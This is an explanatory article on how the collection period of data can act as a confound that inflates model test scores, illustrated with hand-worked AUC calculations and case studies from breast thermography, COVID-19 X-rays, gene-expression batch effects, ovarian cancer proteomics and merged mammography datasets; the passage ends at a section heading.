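# Shortcut Learning from the Collection Period of Evaluation Data

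## What is an acquisition-era confound?

An acquisition-era confound is a flaw in a dataset that can make a model look more capable than it is. Researchers often collect training and test examples over several years, while cameras, protocols, file formats and writing habits change. An example's *acquisition era* is the period in which it was collected, together with the equipment and habits of that period. If most examples of one class come from one era and most examples of the other class come from another, a model can get most answers right by telling the eras apart, whether or not it has the ability being tested. The best measurements of this problem come from medical imaging, but it also affects tests of language models.

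### An invented case

Suppose a clinic wants software that can tell from a photograph of a hand whether the person has a certain joint disease. In 2012 the staff photographed 100 healthy volunteers with an old camera that gave every picture a yellow tint. In 2018 they photographed 100 patients with a new camera that produced bluer pictures. Each photograph has a *label*, healthy or sick, which is the answer the software should give. The staff shuffle the 200 photographs and put 140 of them, with their labels, into a *training set* that the model learns from. The model then correctly labels all of the other 60, which the staff held back as a *test set*.

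The model may have learned what diseased joints look like, or it may just as well have learned that blue pictures show sick people, and we can't tell which from the score. The rule about blue pictures is a *shortcut* because it predicts the label in the dataset without using the property the clinic cares about. The tint is an *era cue*, a feature of the input that reveals when the input was collected. The era itself is the *confound*, a variable associated with both the input and the label, so its effect can be mistaken for the effect of the disease. Once the clinic photographs everybody with the new camera, a model that relies on the shortcut will label everybody as sick.

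As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out, machine-learning papers mostly use "confounder" in a different sense from the causal one, and some use it for the shortcut feature itself (here, the tint). In epidemiology, the textbook confounder is a common cause of two things. The clinic's era doesn't quite fit that definition either, because the year 2018 didn't cause the disease; the staff tied the two together by choosing whom to photograph when. "Era confound" covers any such association, whatever produced it.

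*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularized the term "shortcut learning". It applied the term to a family of failures that researchers already knew as dataset bias, or as the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner for cues.

### AUC, and how to compute it by hand

A model of this kind usually gives each photograph a score, and someone then has to pick a cut-off above which the answer is "sick". Medical studies tend to report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it doesn't depend on the choice of cut-off. The curve plots the share of sick people caught against the share of healthy people wrongly flagged as the cut-off moves. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explains that this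 area is the probability that a randomly chosen sick person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and anything below 0.5 means that sick people tend to score lower than healthy ones.

The same paper gives a rule for working it out. Compare every sick person with every healthy person, write down 1 if the sick one has the higher score, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise, and take the average. With three sick people who score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two healthy people who score 0.6 and 0.1, there are six comparisons:

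| | Healthy, 0.6 | Healthy, 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sick, 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Sick, 0.6 | ½ | 1 |
| Sick, 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

The entries add up to 4.5, and dividing by 6 gives 0.75. In Hanley and McNeil's example, one reader rated 109 CT scans on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. The 58 normal and 51 abnormal scans made 2,958 pairs, the entries added up to 2,642, and the AUC was 0.893.

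AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on what produced that order, so a model that relies on a shortcut can still have a high AUC. In a less tidy version of the clinic example, 90 of the 100 sick people and 10 of the 100 healthy people were photographed with the new camera. Suppose each photograph is scored 1 if it came from the new camera and 0 if it came from the old one. Of the 10,000 pairs of a sick and a healthy person, 8,100 have the sick person on the new camera and the healthy person on the old one, and count 1 each. Another 1,800 are ties and count half, and the remaining 100 count nothing. The total is 9,000 out of 10,000, an AUC of 0.90, although the score uses nothing about the hand in the photograph. Real data can be worse. *Evaluating Federated Vision-Language and Vision-Only Models for Privacy-Aware Breast Cancer Imaging* (Wanniarachchi Kankanamge, Yang and colleagues,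 2026) reports an AUC of 0.974 from the year alone in a public collection of breast heat images.

### Three conditions for an inflated score

An era confound inflates a test score when three things hold at once:

1. The era is recoverable from the input.
2. The era is associated with the label.
3. The association is the same in the test data as in the training data.

For the clinic, one formula holds all three. Let *a* be the share of sick people in the test set who sat for the new camera, and *b* the share of healthy people who did. Let *r* be the probability that the model identifies the camera correctly from the picture (the same for both cameras, and for sick and healthy alike). If the model has picked up from the training set that the new camera means "sick", and uses nothing else, then

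AUC = ½ + ½ (2*r* − 1)(*a* − *b*).

With *r* = 1, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1 this gives back the 0.90 from above.

**Recoverability.** If the staff could strip every trace of the camera from the pictures, the model could only guess which camera was used. Then *r* is ½, the middle bracket is zero, and the AUC is 0.5 however lopsided the collection is. Removing only some of the traces may not be enough, since a model that identifies the camera four times out of five still reaches 0.74. *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point by defining temporal recoverability to require only some signal correlated with the date. In one of the paper's simulations, the inputs carried no information about patients' true risk, but the length of follow-up depended on the date. A model scored near chance when the inputs held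 no trace of the date, and its score rose as the date became easier to recover.

Real images are likely to hold such traces too. *Temporal Image Forensics* (Jöchl and Uhl, 2025) reviews the branch of forensics that dates photographs from the picture alone. Single pixels in a camera's sensor fail permanently, so the number of failed pixels grows with the camera's age. Other clues include dust on the sensor and the clothes, hairstyles and car models in the scene. One network in the review estimated the year of photographs taken between 1930 and 1999 with a mean error of under eight years. That is coarse, but a change of camera or protocol should be a far stronger signal than a change of hairstyle. Jöchl and Uhl also re-examined a method designed to use sensor defects and found that it relied on something else, most likely the content of the scenes. So even specialists in dating images can be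 wrong about which cue their method uses. Healthcare in Europe reports a similar concern for medical images, quoting Brandon Hill, co-author of a 2024 study of knee X-rays, as saying that the algorithm could learn to predict the year in which an X-ray was taken.

A model will not necessarily use a cue just because it is present. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it. In the paper's artificial datasets, one feature matched the label 90% of the time and a second was less reliable but much stronger in the input. When the difference in strength was large enough, neural networks relied more on the less reliable feature. Linear models were much less prone to this, but adding a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to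 cause it. In a version with pictures, a standard image network relied more on whichever object covered more pixels. A tint covers the whole photograph and a swollen joint only a small part of it, so if these results carry over, a model could rely more on an era cue even where the disease indicates the label more reliably.

**Association with the label.** If the tints stay the same but the schedule changes so that the staff photograph 50 healthy and 50 sick people with each camera, the shares *a* and *b* are equal, the last bracket is zero, and the AUC of the camera is 0.5. The model can still distinguish the cameras, but this no longer helps it predict the label in training or testing.

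Few researchers can redo the collection schedule, but some can discard data. Antonijevic and Vidakovic (2026), in *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography*, used a public set of breast images from two machines. They reasoned that if the patients on each machine differed in case mix or acquisition period, a classifier could gain accuracy by recognising the machine. They therefore kept only the images from the main machine, discarding 126 of the 2,006 images. This removes the difference between machines, but would not by itself remove differences between acquisition periods, because a hospital may use one machine for years while its software and settings change.

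**A shortcut raises the test AUC only if the association in the test data runs in the same direction as in the training data.** Suppose the clinic keeps its flawed training set but tests the model on new people, healthy and sick, all photographed with the new camera. The shortcut then gives every photograph the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5. If the association is reversed in the test set, with 10% of the sick and 90% of the healthy on the new camera, the AUC falls to 0.10. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) uses a reversal of this kind to illustrate what a shortcut does when the data change. An association in the same direction but half as strong, with *a* − *b* at 0.4, still raises the AUC to 0.70.

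A random split satisfies this condition because shuffling gives both halves the same mix, apart from chance variation. Geirhos and colleagues show the consequence with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the researchers varied the positions, because it had learned positions instead of shapes. Only a test set with a different layout could have revealed this, and such tests are the minority in medical imaging. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapt large pretrained models to medical images, and could confirm a test on independent outside data in 173 of them (24.5%).

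The formula describes a model that uses only the camera. A real model will probably use both the joints and the tint. Removing any one of the conditions then removes the tint's contribution to the score, and the AUC drops to what the model can achieve from the joints, which need not be 0.5. This may be lower than the AUC of a model trained on balanced data, because training puts less pressure on a model to learn about joints when the tint also predicts the label.

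### Patient leakage, drift and legitimate dates

Era confounds are easy to mistake for another fault, in which images of one patient appear on both sides of the split. Suppose the clinic took three photographs of each hand, and the staff split the data by photograph instead of by patient. A model might then match a scar in a test photograph to the same scar in a training photograph and repeat that photograph's label. This is *leakage*: information reaches the model that would not be available, or would not predict the label, in real use. A patient-level split prevents this by keeping all of one person's images on the same side. It does not remove the tint, because the sick people in the test set were also photographed with the new camera. An era confound is also leakage in this broad sense, but the leaked information is about a whole group of images. Antonijevic and Vidakovic draw the same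 parallel for machines, arguing that recognising a scanner shared by many patients inflates a score just as recognising a single patient does.

*Drift* is the ordinary change of the world, or of the equipment, over time. If the clinic buys a third camera in 2021 and uses it for everyone, a model trained on the older pictures may start to make mistakes. Drift tends to make a model perform worse in use than it did in testing, but it does not inflate the original test score. Drift can create an era confound when the proportion of healthy to sick people changes along with it. The change of camera between 2012 and 2018 would have been plain drift if that proportion had been the same before and after.

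Sometimes, though, the date predicts the label because the disease has become more common. Suppose the clinic photographs 1,000 unselected people off the street in each of the two years, and the share who have the disease rises from 5% to 20% in between. A later photograph is then more likely to show a sick person. Xu and colleagues call this event drift. They include it in their simulations as a control, with a risk that rises about four and a half times over eight years, to avoid mistaking real change for an artefact. In practice, it matters whether the link between date and label would hold for the people on whom the clinic will use the model. It may well hold, at least for a while, if it comes from the spread of the disease, but it won't if it comes from the order in which the staff recruited volunteers and patients.

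Even when the date is a legitimate predictor, it makes an AUC harder to interpret. In the clinic with the spreading disease, 80% of the sick people and about 46% of the healthy ones come from the later year, so the date alone gives an AUC of 0.67. That AUC reflects a real difference in how common the disease was in each year, but the date can't help distinguish a sick person from a healthy one seen on the same day.

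## How did the year of a photograph predict breast disease in one dataset?

The AUC of 0.974 from the year alone comes from a study by Wanniarachchi Kankanamge and colleagues, which mainly examined how well hospitals could train a breast-imaging model together without sharing patients' images. Their models scored very well on one of two datasets, and the researchers then checked whether anything other than disease could explain the score.

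### The images and the task

Thermography uses an infrared camera to record heat from the skin. In *Why Do Radiologists Disown Breast Thermography?*, Goñi-Arana, Pérez-Martín and Díez (2025) explain that malignant tumours grow extra blood vessels and so give off more heat than healthy tissue. A warm patch, or a temperature difference between the breasts, can therefore be a sign of cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared thermography devices only for use alongside a main test such as mammography.

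The first dataset, BCD, derives from DMR-IR, a public database of breast heat images from Brazil. The model has to tell "normal" from "sick", which can mean either cancer or a benign condition because the released records don't separate them. The researchers left out everyone whose diagnosis was unknown and split the rest by patient. The training set had 151 patients, and the test set had 53 images from 52 patients.

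The study used federated training. Each of 20 simulated hospitals trained on its own share of the images and sent a central server only its changes to the model. A second set of runs added differential privacy, which uses random noise to hide each hospital's contribution, but in this set-up the noise obscured most of what the models had learned. The results below come from the runs without noise.

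All five models had already been trained on other images. Four were CLIP models, which learn by matching images to text, and the fifth was trained only on labelled photographs. The table gives each model's AUC with its 95% confidence interval, which reflects how much the AUC could change with a different sample of test patients.

| Ranking by | BCD: normal or sick | Second dataset: benign or malignant |
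| --- | --- | --- |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.990 (0.97–1.00) | 0.570 (0.33–0.81) |
| LAION CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.987 (0.96–1.00) | 0.563 (0.30–0.81) |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.979 (0.94–1.00) | 0.504 (0.24–0.78) |
| ViT-B/16, no text | 0.970 (0.93–1.00) | 0.637 (0.39–0.87) |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.940 (0.87–0.99) | 0.526 (0.29–0.78) |
| Year alone | 0.974 | – |

The BCD file names contain the date of each image, so the researchers could add the last row. Ranking the women by year alone did better than two of the five models and slightly worse than the other three.

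### Working out the year's AUC by hand

Wanniarachchi Kankanamge and colleagues don't list how many images of each class come from each year, but one can infer the numbers from what they do report:

- For each model they give the share of sick images it caught and the share of normal images it passed. These shares fit 24 sick and 29 normal images, which add up to 53.
- Of the 15 images from 2013, 13 are normal, so 2 are sick.
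- The two classes overlap only in 2013 and 2014, and those years together hold 14 normal and 7 sick images. That leaves 1 normal and 5 sick for 2014.
- All images from 2012 are normal and all from 2015 onwards are sick, so the remaining 15 normal images belong to 2012 and the remaining 17 sick ones to 2015–2020.

| Year | Normal | Sick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | 15 | 0 |
| 2013 | 13 | 2 |
| 2014 | 1 | 5 |
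| 2015–2020 | 0 | 17 |

We can use the year as the score, so that a later image counts as more likely to be sick. Comparing every sick image with every normal one gives 24 × 29 = 696 pairs.

Each of the 15 normal images from 2012 is earlier than all 24 sick ones, which gives 15 × 24 = 360 points. Each of the 13 normal images from 2013 ties with 2 sick ones (1 point) and is earlier than the other 22 (22 points), which gives 13 × 23 = 299 points. The one normal image from 2014 is later than 2 sick ones (0 points), ties with 5 (2.5 points) and is earlier than 17 (17 points), which gives 19.5 points. The total is 678.5 out of 696, an AUC of 0.975.

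The researchers report 0.974 because they counted patients instead of images, and one patient has two images. Counting her once gives 0.974 if she is a normal case from 2012 or a diseased case from 2015 or later. The inferred counts also reproduce the researchers' figure of 0.821 for 2013 and 2014 alone. The 14 normal and 7 diseased images from those years form 98 pairs. The 13 normal images from 2013 contribute 13 × (1 + 5) = 78 points and the one from 2014 contributes 2.5, for a total of 80.5 out of 98, or 0.821.

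The table also shows that a rough indication of the date would be enough to classify most of the images correctly. A rule that labeled images from before 2014 "normal" and all later ones "sick" would correctly classify 28 of the 29 normal images and 22 of the 24 sick ones, or 50 of 53. LAION CLIP, the most accurate of the five models at the standard cut-off of 0.5, also classified 50 of 53 correctly. The comparison slightly favors the date rule, since its 2014 cut-off comes from looking at the test set. The formula from the clinic example gives the date rule an AUC of 0.94, about the same as the weakest of the five models.

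Only 31 of the 696 pairs consist of two images from the same year. In the other 665, choosing by date gives the wrong answer just twice. A test like this can hardly distinguish a model that recognises disease from one that recognises the year.

### Did the models use the era?

The researchers can't rule out that the models used the year of the photograph, so they can't attribute the high scores to the heat patterns of disease. The study doesn't prove that the models did this.

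One piece of evidence is how closely the models' scores follow the year. The researchers measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated. Depending on the model, the scores correlated with the year at 0.76 to 0.83 and with the diagnosis at 0.75 to 0.84. The two correlations look about equally strong, as one would expect when year and diagnosis are nearly interchangeable.

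From the inferred counts, year and diagnosis correlate at about 0.85. If a model's scores were linked to the year only through the diagnosis, their correlation with the year should be roughly their correlation with the diagnosis (at most 0.84) times 0.85, so at most about 0.71. For all five models, it is higher. The scores therefore seem to rise with the year even among women with the same diagnosis, as they would if the models were using an era cue. This is a rough calculation, though, and I wouldn't put much weight on it.

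With 53 images, chance could explain part of the gap, and so could a real change in the patients, for instance if the sick women who came later had more advanced disease.

The researchers' sample images give another reason for suspicion. The normal and sick women in them differ systematically in framing, field of view and posture. Like the clinic's tint, these differences affect the whole image. But this is a judgement by eye from a few examples, and the researchers did not measure how well a model could predict the year from the images.

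It's also quite possible that the models learned something about disease. Goñi-Arana and co-workers reviewed 22 clinical studies and found that thermography caught 88.5% of cancers and correctly cleared 71.8% of women without cancer, though results varied widely between studies. A model trained on BCD could have used both real heat patterns and the era. Three of the five models scored slightly higher than the year alone, but the year's score of 0.974 lies within each of their confidence intervals, so the difference doesn't show that they used anything more than the date.

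The test is also small, and the researchers trained each model from a single random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Another seed might have produced a model that relied more or less on the disease. The confidence intervals don't include this variation, because they reflect only the choice of test patients. Restricting the test to the years with both classes doesn't help much, because it leaves 21 images and the year still predicts the diagnosis in them.

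### Why agreement between the models is weak evidence

The five models ranked the BCD test images in much the same order. The mean rank correlation across the ten pairs of models was 0.860, and no pair was below 0.80. This agreement is not necessarily evidence that the models are right, as it might be if five doctors independently reached the same diagnosis.

But the models were not fully independent, because they learned from the same images with the same labels. A cue that was easy for one to find was probably easy for all. Five models that had learned the blue tint in the clinic example would agree about every photograph. Wanniarachchi Kankanamge and colleagues make the same argument about BCD, that different architectures should converge when the data contain a conspicuous cue, whether or not the cue is related to disease.

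The agreement is stronger than the diagnosis can explain. If two models had nothing in common except that both tracked the diagnosis, their correlation would be at most 0.71 by the product rule. The models must therefore also rank women similarly within the normal group, the sick group, or both. The shared cue could be the era, the severity of disease, or something unrelated to either, such as body size.

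In the second dataset, the same five models had a mean correlation of 0.397, and all ten pairs agreed more than they disagreed, although none of the models had an AUC clearly above chance. So models can produce similar rankings even when none has been shown to recognise the disease.

### A dataset from a single study

The second dataset comes from a hospital in Cali, Colombia. According to its page, *Breast Thermography* (Diaz, 2024), the team took all the images in one doctor's office in 2021 and 2022. They used one camera at a distance of one metre, kept the room at 22–24 °C and followed one protocol for preparing the patients. The images show 119 women, 84 with benign conditions and 35 with malignant ones. The test set included 24 of the women (15 benign, 9 malignant), and the researchers averaged each model's scores over three views of each woman.

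On these images the AUCs ranged from 0.504 to 0.637, and every confidence interval included 0.5. Wanniarachchi Kankanamge and colleagues think the gap exists mainly because BCD offers a shortcut and the Cali dataset doesn't. That is plausible because the team used one room, one camera and one protocol, so an image should hold few traces of when they took it. Even if the malignant cases had clustered in one of the two years, a model would have had trouble exploiting the pattern.

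Attallah (2025) found a similar gap with a different method in *Harnessing infrared thermography and multi-convolutional neural networks for early breast cancer detection*. Her system reached 100% accuracy on DMR-IR images but 79.3% on the Cali dataset, where always answering "benign" would be right for about 71% of the women.

Still, neither comparison isolates the effect of the era, because the tasks also differ. Telling a benign lump from a malignant one is probably harder than telling a healthy breast from a diseased one, so some of the gap would likely remain even if the same camera had been used throughout. The results from Cali are too imprecise to show whether the models learned anything. With 24 patients, the intervals are wide, and the best model's runs from 0.39 to 0.87, which is consistent with either a useless model or a fairly good one.

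### What this means for earlier results on DMR-IR

DMR-IR was the only public dataset of breast heat images until 2024, so much of the evidence that neural networks can classify such images comes from it. Attallah lists several earlier systems with accuracies above 98%.

Patient leakage probably explains some of these scores. In *A CNN-BASED METHODOLOGY FOR BREAST CANCER DIAGNOSIS USING THERMAL IMAGES*, Zuluaga-Gomez, Al Masry and colleagues (2019) used 20 images of each of 57 patients from the database. Their best initial network was 99% accurate when images of one woman could fall on both sides of the split, and 86% accurate when they kept the patients apart. They later found a network that reached 92% with patients kept apart. That split did not control for the dates, however, so an era cue could still account for part of the 92%.

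Other precautions in this literature also don't account for when the photographs were taken. *A Computational Method to Assist the Diagnosis of Breast Disease* used 32 sick patients and drew 32 healthy ones at random from the database. This gives equal numbers of each class, but if most healthy women in the database were photographed in the early years, most of the 32 probably were too. *Cross-Validation Deep Learning for Breast Cancer Detection Using DMR-IR Infrared Images* reports an average accuracy of 92.79% from five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. If the year predicts the diagnosis in the whole dataset, it will tend to do so in every fifth.

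The era may not explain all these results. The studies selected different patients, and Zuluaga-Gomez and co-workers list numbers from 22 to 216. If a study happened to take its healthy and sick women from the same years, the era would not separate the two groups. BCD also differs from the database as others describe it. About 45% of BCD's test images show sick women, whereas Goñi-Arana and co-workers counted 48 sick patients among 287, or 17%.

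No earlier study seems to have compared the dates in DMR-IR with the diagnoses. *Quality analysis of a breast thermal images database* (Pérez-Martín and Sánchez-Cauce, 2023) comes closest. It reports 365 anomalies in the personal data, clinical data and images, none of which were mentioned in the more than 40 papers that had used the database. But an era confound doesn't depend on such errors, since the year could predict the disease even if every date and diagnosis were correct. Earlier research teams that still have their file lists could calculate the year's AUC for their own test sets without retraining a model, provided the file names contain dates, as they do in BCD.

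## How do collection dates become tied to labels?

In the BCD test set, nearly all the healthy women were imaged before 2014 and nearly all the sick women from 2014 onwards. Such a pattern can arise without planning when healthy and sick people take part in separate projects, a laboratory processes samples in batches, someone merges existing datasets, or researchers change equipment during a long study.

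### Healthy and sick people from separate projects

When COVID-19 appeared, researchers who wanted a model to detect it on chest X-rays had very few X-rays of infected people and a great many from before the pandemic. Many of these researchers gathered COVID-19 cases from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and took the X-rays of people without COVID-19 from a public collection that predated the pandemic. A model could therefore infer an X-ray's label from any feature that showed which period it came from.

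In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a dataset of this kind to find out what such models learn. They used 408 X-rays of 262 COVID-19 patients from an online repository and 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients from a single US hospital. A network trained on these images did very well on new images from the same sources. It lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

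The researchers had chosen the Spanish data as a fairer dataset, with both halves from one region and published by one research team. But the 96,270 negative X-rays came from a single hospital before the pandemic, and the 1,596 positive ones came from several hospitals during it. Like the models trained on the first dataset, models trained on the Spanish data scored high on test images from their own dataset and low on the other. Matching the region couldn't remove the difference in era. No X-ray from before the pandemic shows COVID-19, so the researchers would have needed negative X-rays taken during the pandemic. The two halves also differed in the number of hospitals, so the era may not explain the whole drop in scores.

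A model can also do badly in new hospitals for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, and DeGrave and colleagues tested some of these. They tried two simpler models in case their network was so complex that it picked up irrelevant detail, but these did no better. Another possible reason was that the COVID-19 images from scientific papers showed unusually visible disease, while many of the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but normal-looking lungs. The researchers relabelled the Spanish X-rays so that only those with signs noted by a radiologist counted as positive, and the drop in performance remained.

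The researchers then looked for the cues using saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence a model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark left and right. These letters differed in style between the sources. To test whether they mattered, the researchers swapped them between one COVID-19 X-ray and one negative X-ray. The model's odds of COVID-19 fell about 280-fold for the first image and rose about a million-fold for the second. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had a larger effect on the first image, and only four did on the second. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

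Each of these striking effects comes from only one or two images. The models probably also learned something about the disease. When the researchers trained another kind of network to redraw negative X-rays to look positive, it changed the haze in the lungs as well as the letters and borders. DeGrave and colleagues inferred from several experiments, without measuring it directly, that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease.

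The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and a news item from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) describes the models it examined as relying on shortcuts instead of pathology. Later work broadly agrees. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* notes that very few of the many models from the pandemic performed well in real clinical tests, and names shortcuts as one cause. *Mask of Truth* hid different parts of medical images from networks and found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. It also warns that a model can look at the right part of an image and still use the wrong feature there, so a saliency map that highlights the lungs is weak evidence that the model isn't using a shortcut.

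DeGrave and colleagues point to earlier work on other diseases that, like COVID-19 research, took its positive and negative images from different sources. When the disease is new, using older collections makes a gap in time between the two sets unavoidable.

### Laboratory samples processed in batches

A blood or tissue sample has a processing date as well as a collection date. Chemicals, machines and room conditions vary from one batch of samples to the next, and biologists call the resulting differences *batch effects*. If a laboratory processes one group's samples before another's, a batch effect can look like a difference between the groups.

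#### Gene activity in two populations

In 2007, Spielman and colleagues reported that about a quarter of 4,197 genes differed in activity between cells from people of European ancestry and cells from people of Chinese and Japanese ancestry. They used microarrays, chips that record the activity of thousands of genes in one sample. According to their methods section, they randomized the growing and processing of the cells to eliminate batch effects.

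In *On the design and analysis of gene expression studies in human populations*, Akey, Biswas and colleagues (2007) read the date in each raw file's header. The laboratory had processed most of the European samples in 2003 and 2004, and all of the Asian ones in 2005 and 2006.

They then estimated how many genes differed in activity between various groups. Each gene gets a P value, which is small when chance alone would rarely produce a difference as large as the one observed. If no gene really differed, the P values would spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a surplus of small ones indicates how many genes differ. This estimate is higher than Spielman's count, which included only genes that passed a very strict threshold.

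| Comparison | Genes estimated to differ |
| --- | --- |
| European and Asian ancestry | 78% |
| Years of processing, all samples | 94% |
| European and Asian ancestry, adjusted for year | 0% |
| Years of processing, European samples only | 79% |

Akey and colleagues first became suspicious of the 78% figure because they had recently estimated that only about 17% of genes differ between people of European and African ancestry. Their study was smaller, which makes differences harder to detect, so they repeatedly drew equally small groups from Spielman's data. On average, 43% of genes still differed.

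The last row is the best evidence of a batch effect, because everyone in it has European ancestry and the year of processing alone separates the groups. The 0% in the third row doesn't show that the two populations have the same gene activity. Separating the effect of ancestry from that of the year requires people of both ancestries processed in the same years, and at most four people in the European group could have provided this comparison. Adjusting for the year therefore removes any real difference between the populations along with the batch effect. Akey and colleagues wrote only that nobody could attribute the differences uniquely to biology.

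Spielman and Cheung replied in the same issue. They agreed that batch and population were completely confounded, and that the randomization described in their methods section had not taken place. They said the mistaken description arose because the laboratory had grown some other cell lines in the same batch as the Asian ones. But they stood by their results, citing a study by another group that they said confirmed them. They added that Akey and colleagues had examined only part of their paper, which had also linked many of the differences to specific genetic variants. Akey and colleagues answered that any variant more common in one batch than in the other can seem to affect gene activity because of the same confounding. So the finding could well be right for some genes, but we can't tell which ones from the original data.

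#### A blood test for ovarian cancer

A similar dispute concerned a test that seemed close to perfect. Petricoin, Ardekani and colleagues (2002) wanted to detect ovarian cancer early from proteins in the blood. They put serum on a coated chip, released molecules from it with a laser and timed how long these took to reach a detector. Lighter molecules arrive sooner, so the arrival times give a spectrum, a curve showing the amount of material at each of about 15,200 masses (strictly, ratios of mass to electric charge). A search program looked for a handful of points on the curve that separated 50 women with cancer from 50 without. On 116 new samples, the pattern it found identified all 50 cancers, including 18 at the earliest stage, and correctly classified 63 of the 66 women without cancer.

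The group posted its spectra online, along with two further sets, and Baggerly, Morris and Coombes (2004) reanalysed all three in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum*. In the first set, the program had put all 16 samples from women with benign disease in their own category, neither healthy nor cancerous. Those 16 spectra closely resembled the spectra in the second set, for which the laboratory had run the same blood on a different type of chip. The laboratory had apparently changed its procedure before it finished the first set, so the program's apparent success may have come from detecting that change instead of the disease.

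The third set contained new samples from 91 healthy women and 162 women with cancer. Baggerly and colleagues separated the two groups perfectly using only two points on the curve, at 2.79 and 245.2. They said both points were in a region of noise, where the instrument should record nothing about the patient. Perfect separation of 253 samples is almost impossible by chance, so they concluded that the laboratory had treated the two groups differently.

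Petricoin's group objected that readings so far outside the calibrated range are unreliable, that small molecules might carry real information about cancer, and that it had mixed healthy and cancerous samples at random on each chip. Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007) responded in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data* that by December 2004 the group had stated on its website that it had not randomized these samples, so that it could evaluate a robot that prepared them.

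Other researchers had offered a different defence of the data, that 18 points they had chosen to separate the groups in the second set also separated them perfectly in the third. But Baggerly and colleagues found that 18 points chosen at random separated the groups in the third set almost as well. And at 13 of the original 18 points, women with cancer had higher readings than healthy women in one set but lower readings in the other, which makes a biological explanation hard to defend.

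A later experiment with a more precise instrument had the clearest link between time and label. The laboratory ran every healthy sample before every cancer sample, and the machine developed a fault partway through the cancer samples. The original group replied that it had planned this order and had never claimed to randomize that experiment. The group therefore didn't misdescribe the experiment, but the result is still unreliable, because a drifting instrument can produce perfect accuracy on data collected in this order whether or not the blood contains any sign of cancer.

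Blood proteins may still be useful for detecting ovarian cancer. Baggerly and colleagues blamed the design and analysis, not the technology, and wrote that they would probably have supported publication of the first study. That study soundly divided its samples at random into training and test sets, but the division could not remove any earlier difference in how the laboratory had handled the groups.

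The acquisition eras in these experiments may have lasted only a few days or weeks. An era can be this short as long as something about the measurement changes between one group and the next.

### Merging existing datasets

Researchers who need more examples of a rare disease often add cases that other teams have published. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, tested whether this helps with breast screening. Their main dataset holds 5,997 exams, 149 of them suspicious, from a screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada. They added abnormal cases from two public collections. CBIS-DDSM contains scanned X-ray films from a database that dates to 1996, and CMMD contains digital images of 1,775 patients in China.

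The outside collections contain no normal screening exams, so every normal exam in the merged training data came from Newfoundland and Labrador. A model could therefore label every training image from elsewhere as abnormal and always be correct. It could use the difference between scanned film and two kinds of digital image as a cue, like the yellow and blue tint in the clinic example.

The researchers tried to make the images comparable by cropping each one to the breast, blacking out the background, turning every breast to face the same way and rescaling the brightness to the same range. They then trained a simple classifier on the output of a network that had already learned from other mammograms, without changing the network itself.

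This classifier correctly identified the source dataset for between 98.8% and 100% of the images in each dataset, with an average AUC of 0.9998, even though all the images had been preprocessed identically. The network had never been trained to tell these datasets apart, so the differences must be easy to detect even with a general mammography model.

The outside cases also made screening worse. The researchers tested every version of the model on the same held-out exams from Newfoundland and Labrador:

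| Training data | AUC | Suspicious images caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newfoundland and Labrador only | 0.737 | 66% |
| With CMMD cases | 0.644 | 55% |
| With CBIS-DDSM cases | 0.640 | 55% |
| With both | 0.620 | 53% |

Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues think the added cases pushed the model towards detecting the source of an image instead of disease. That would fit this table, because a source cue is useless when every test image comes from the same programme. But it doesn't fit their results on test sets that included abnormal cases from outside the programme. Recognizing the source should have helped a lot there, and the AUCs were only 0.648 to 0.653.

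The reported overall AUC of 0.653 is oddly low. If the model trained with CMMD cases had ranked every CMMD image in the mixed test above every normal one, and had again scored 0.644 on the local cases, this AUC would mean that only about one in 40 of the abnormal images came from CMMD. The real share was probably much higher, since CMMD has 1,775 patients and the screening programme had 149 suspicious exams. The model therefore seems to have made little use of a cue that was almost perfectly available to it, and the paper doesn't explain why.

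The scores may also be lower because the outside collections hold mostly obvious cancers, which may teach a model little about the subtle signs that matter in screening. This doesn't explain the mixed tests either. The study is good evidence that merging datasets can make the source correlate with the label and that standard preprocessing leaves the source recoverable, but it is weaker evidence that the model used the source as a shortcut. It also can't separate the effect of collection date from the effects of country, equipment and patients, because the collections differ in all of these.

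### Equipment and sites in one long study

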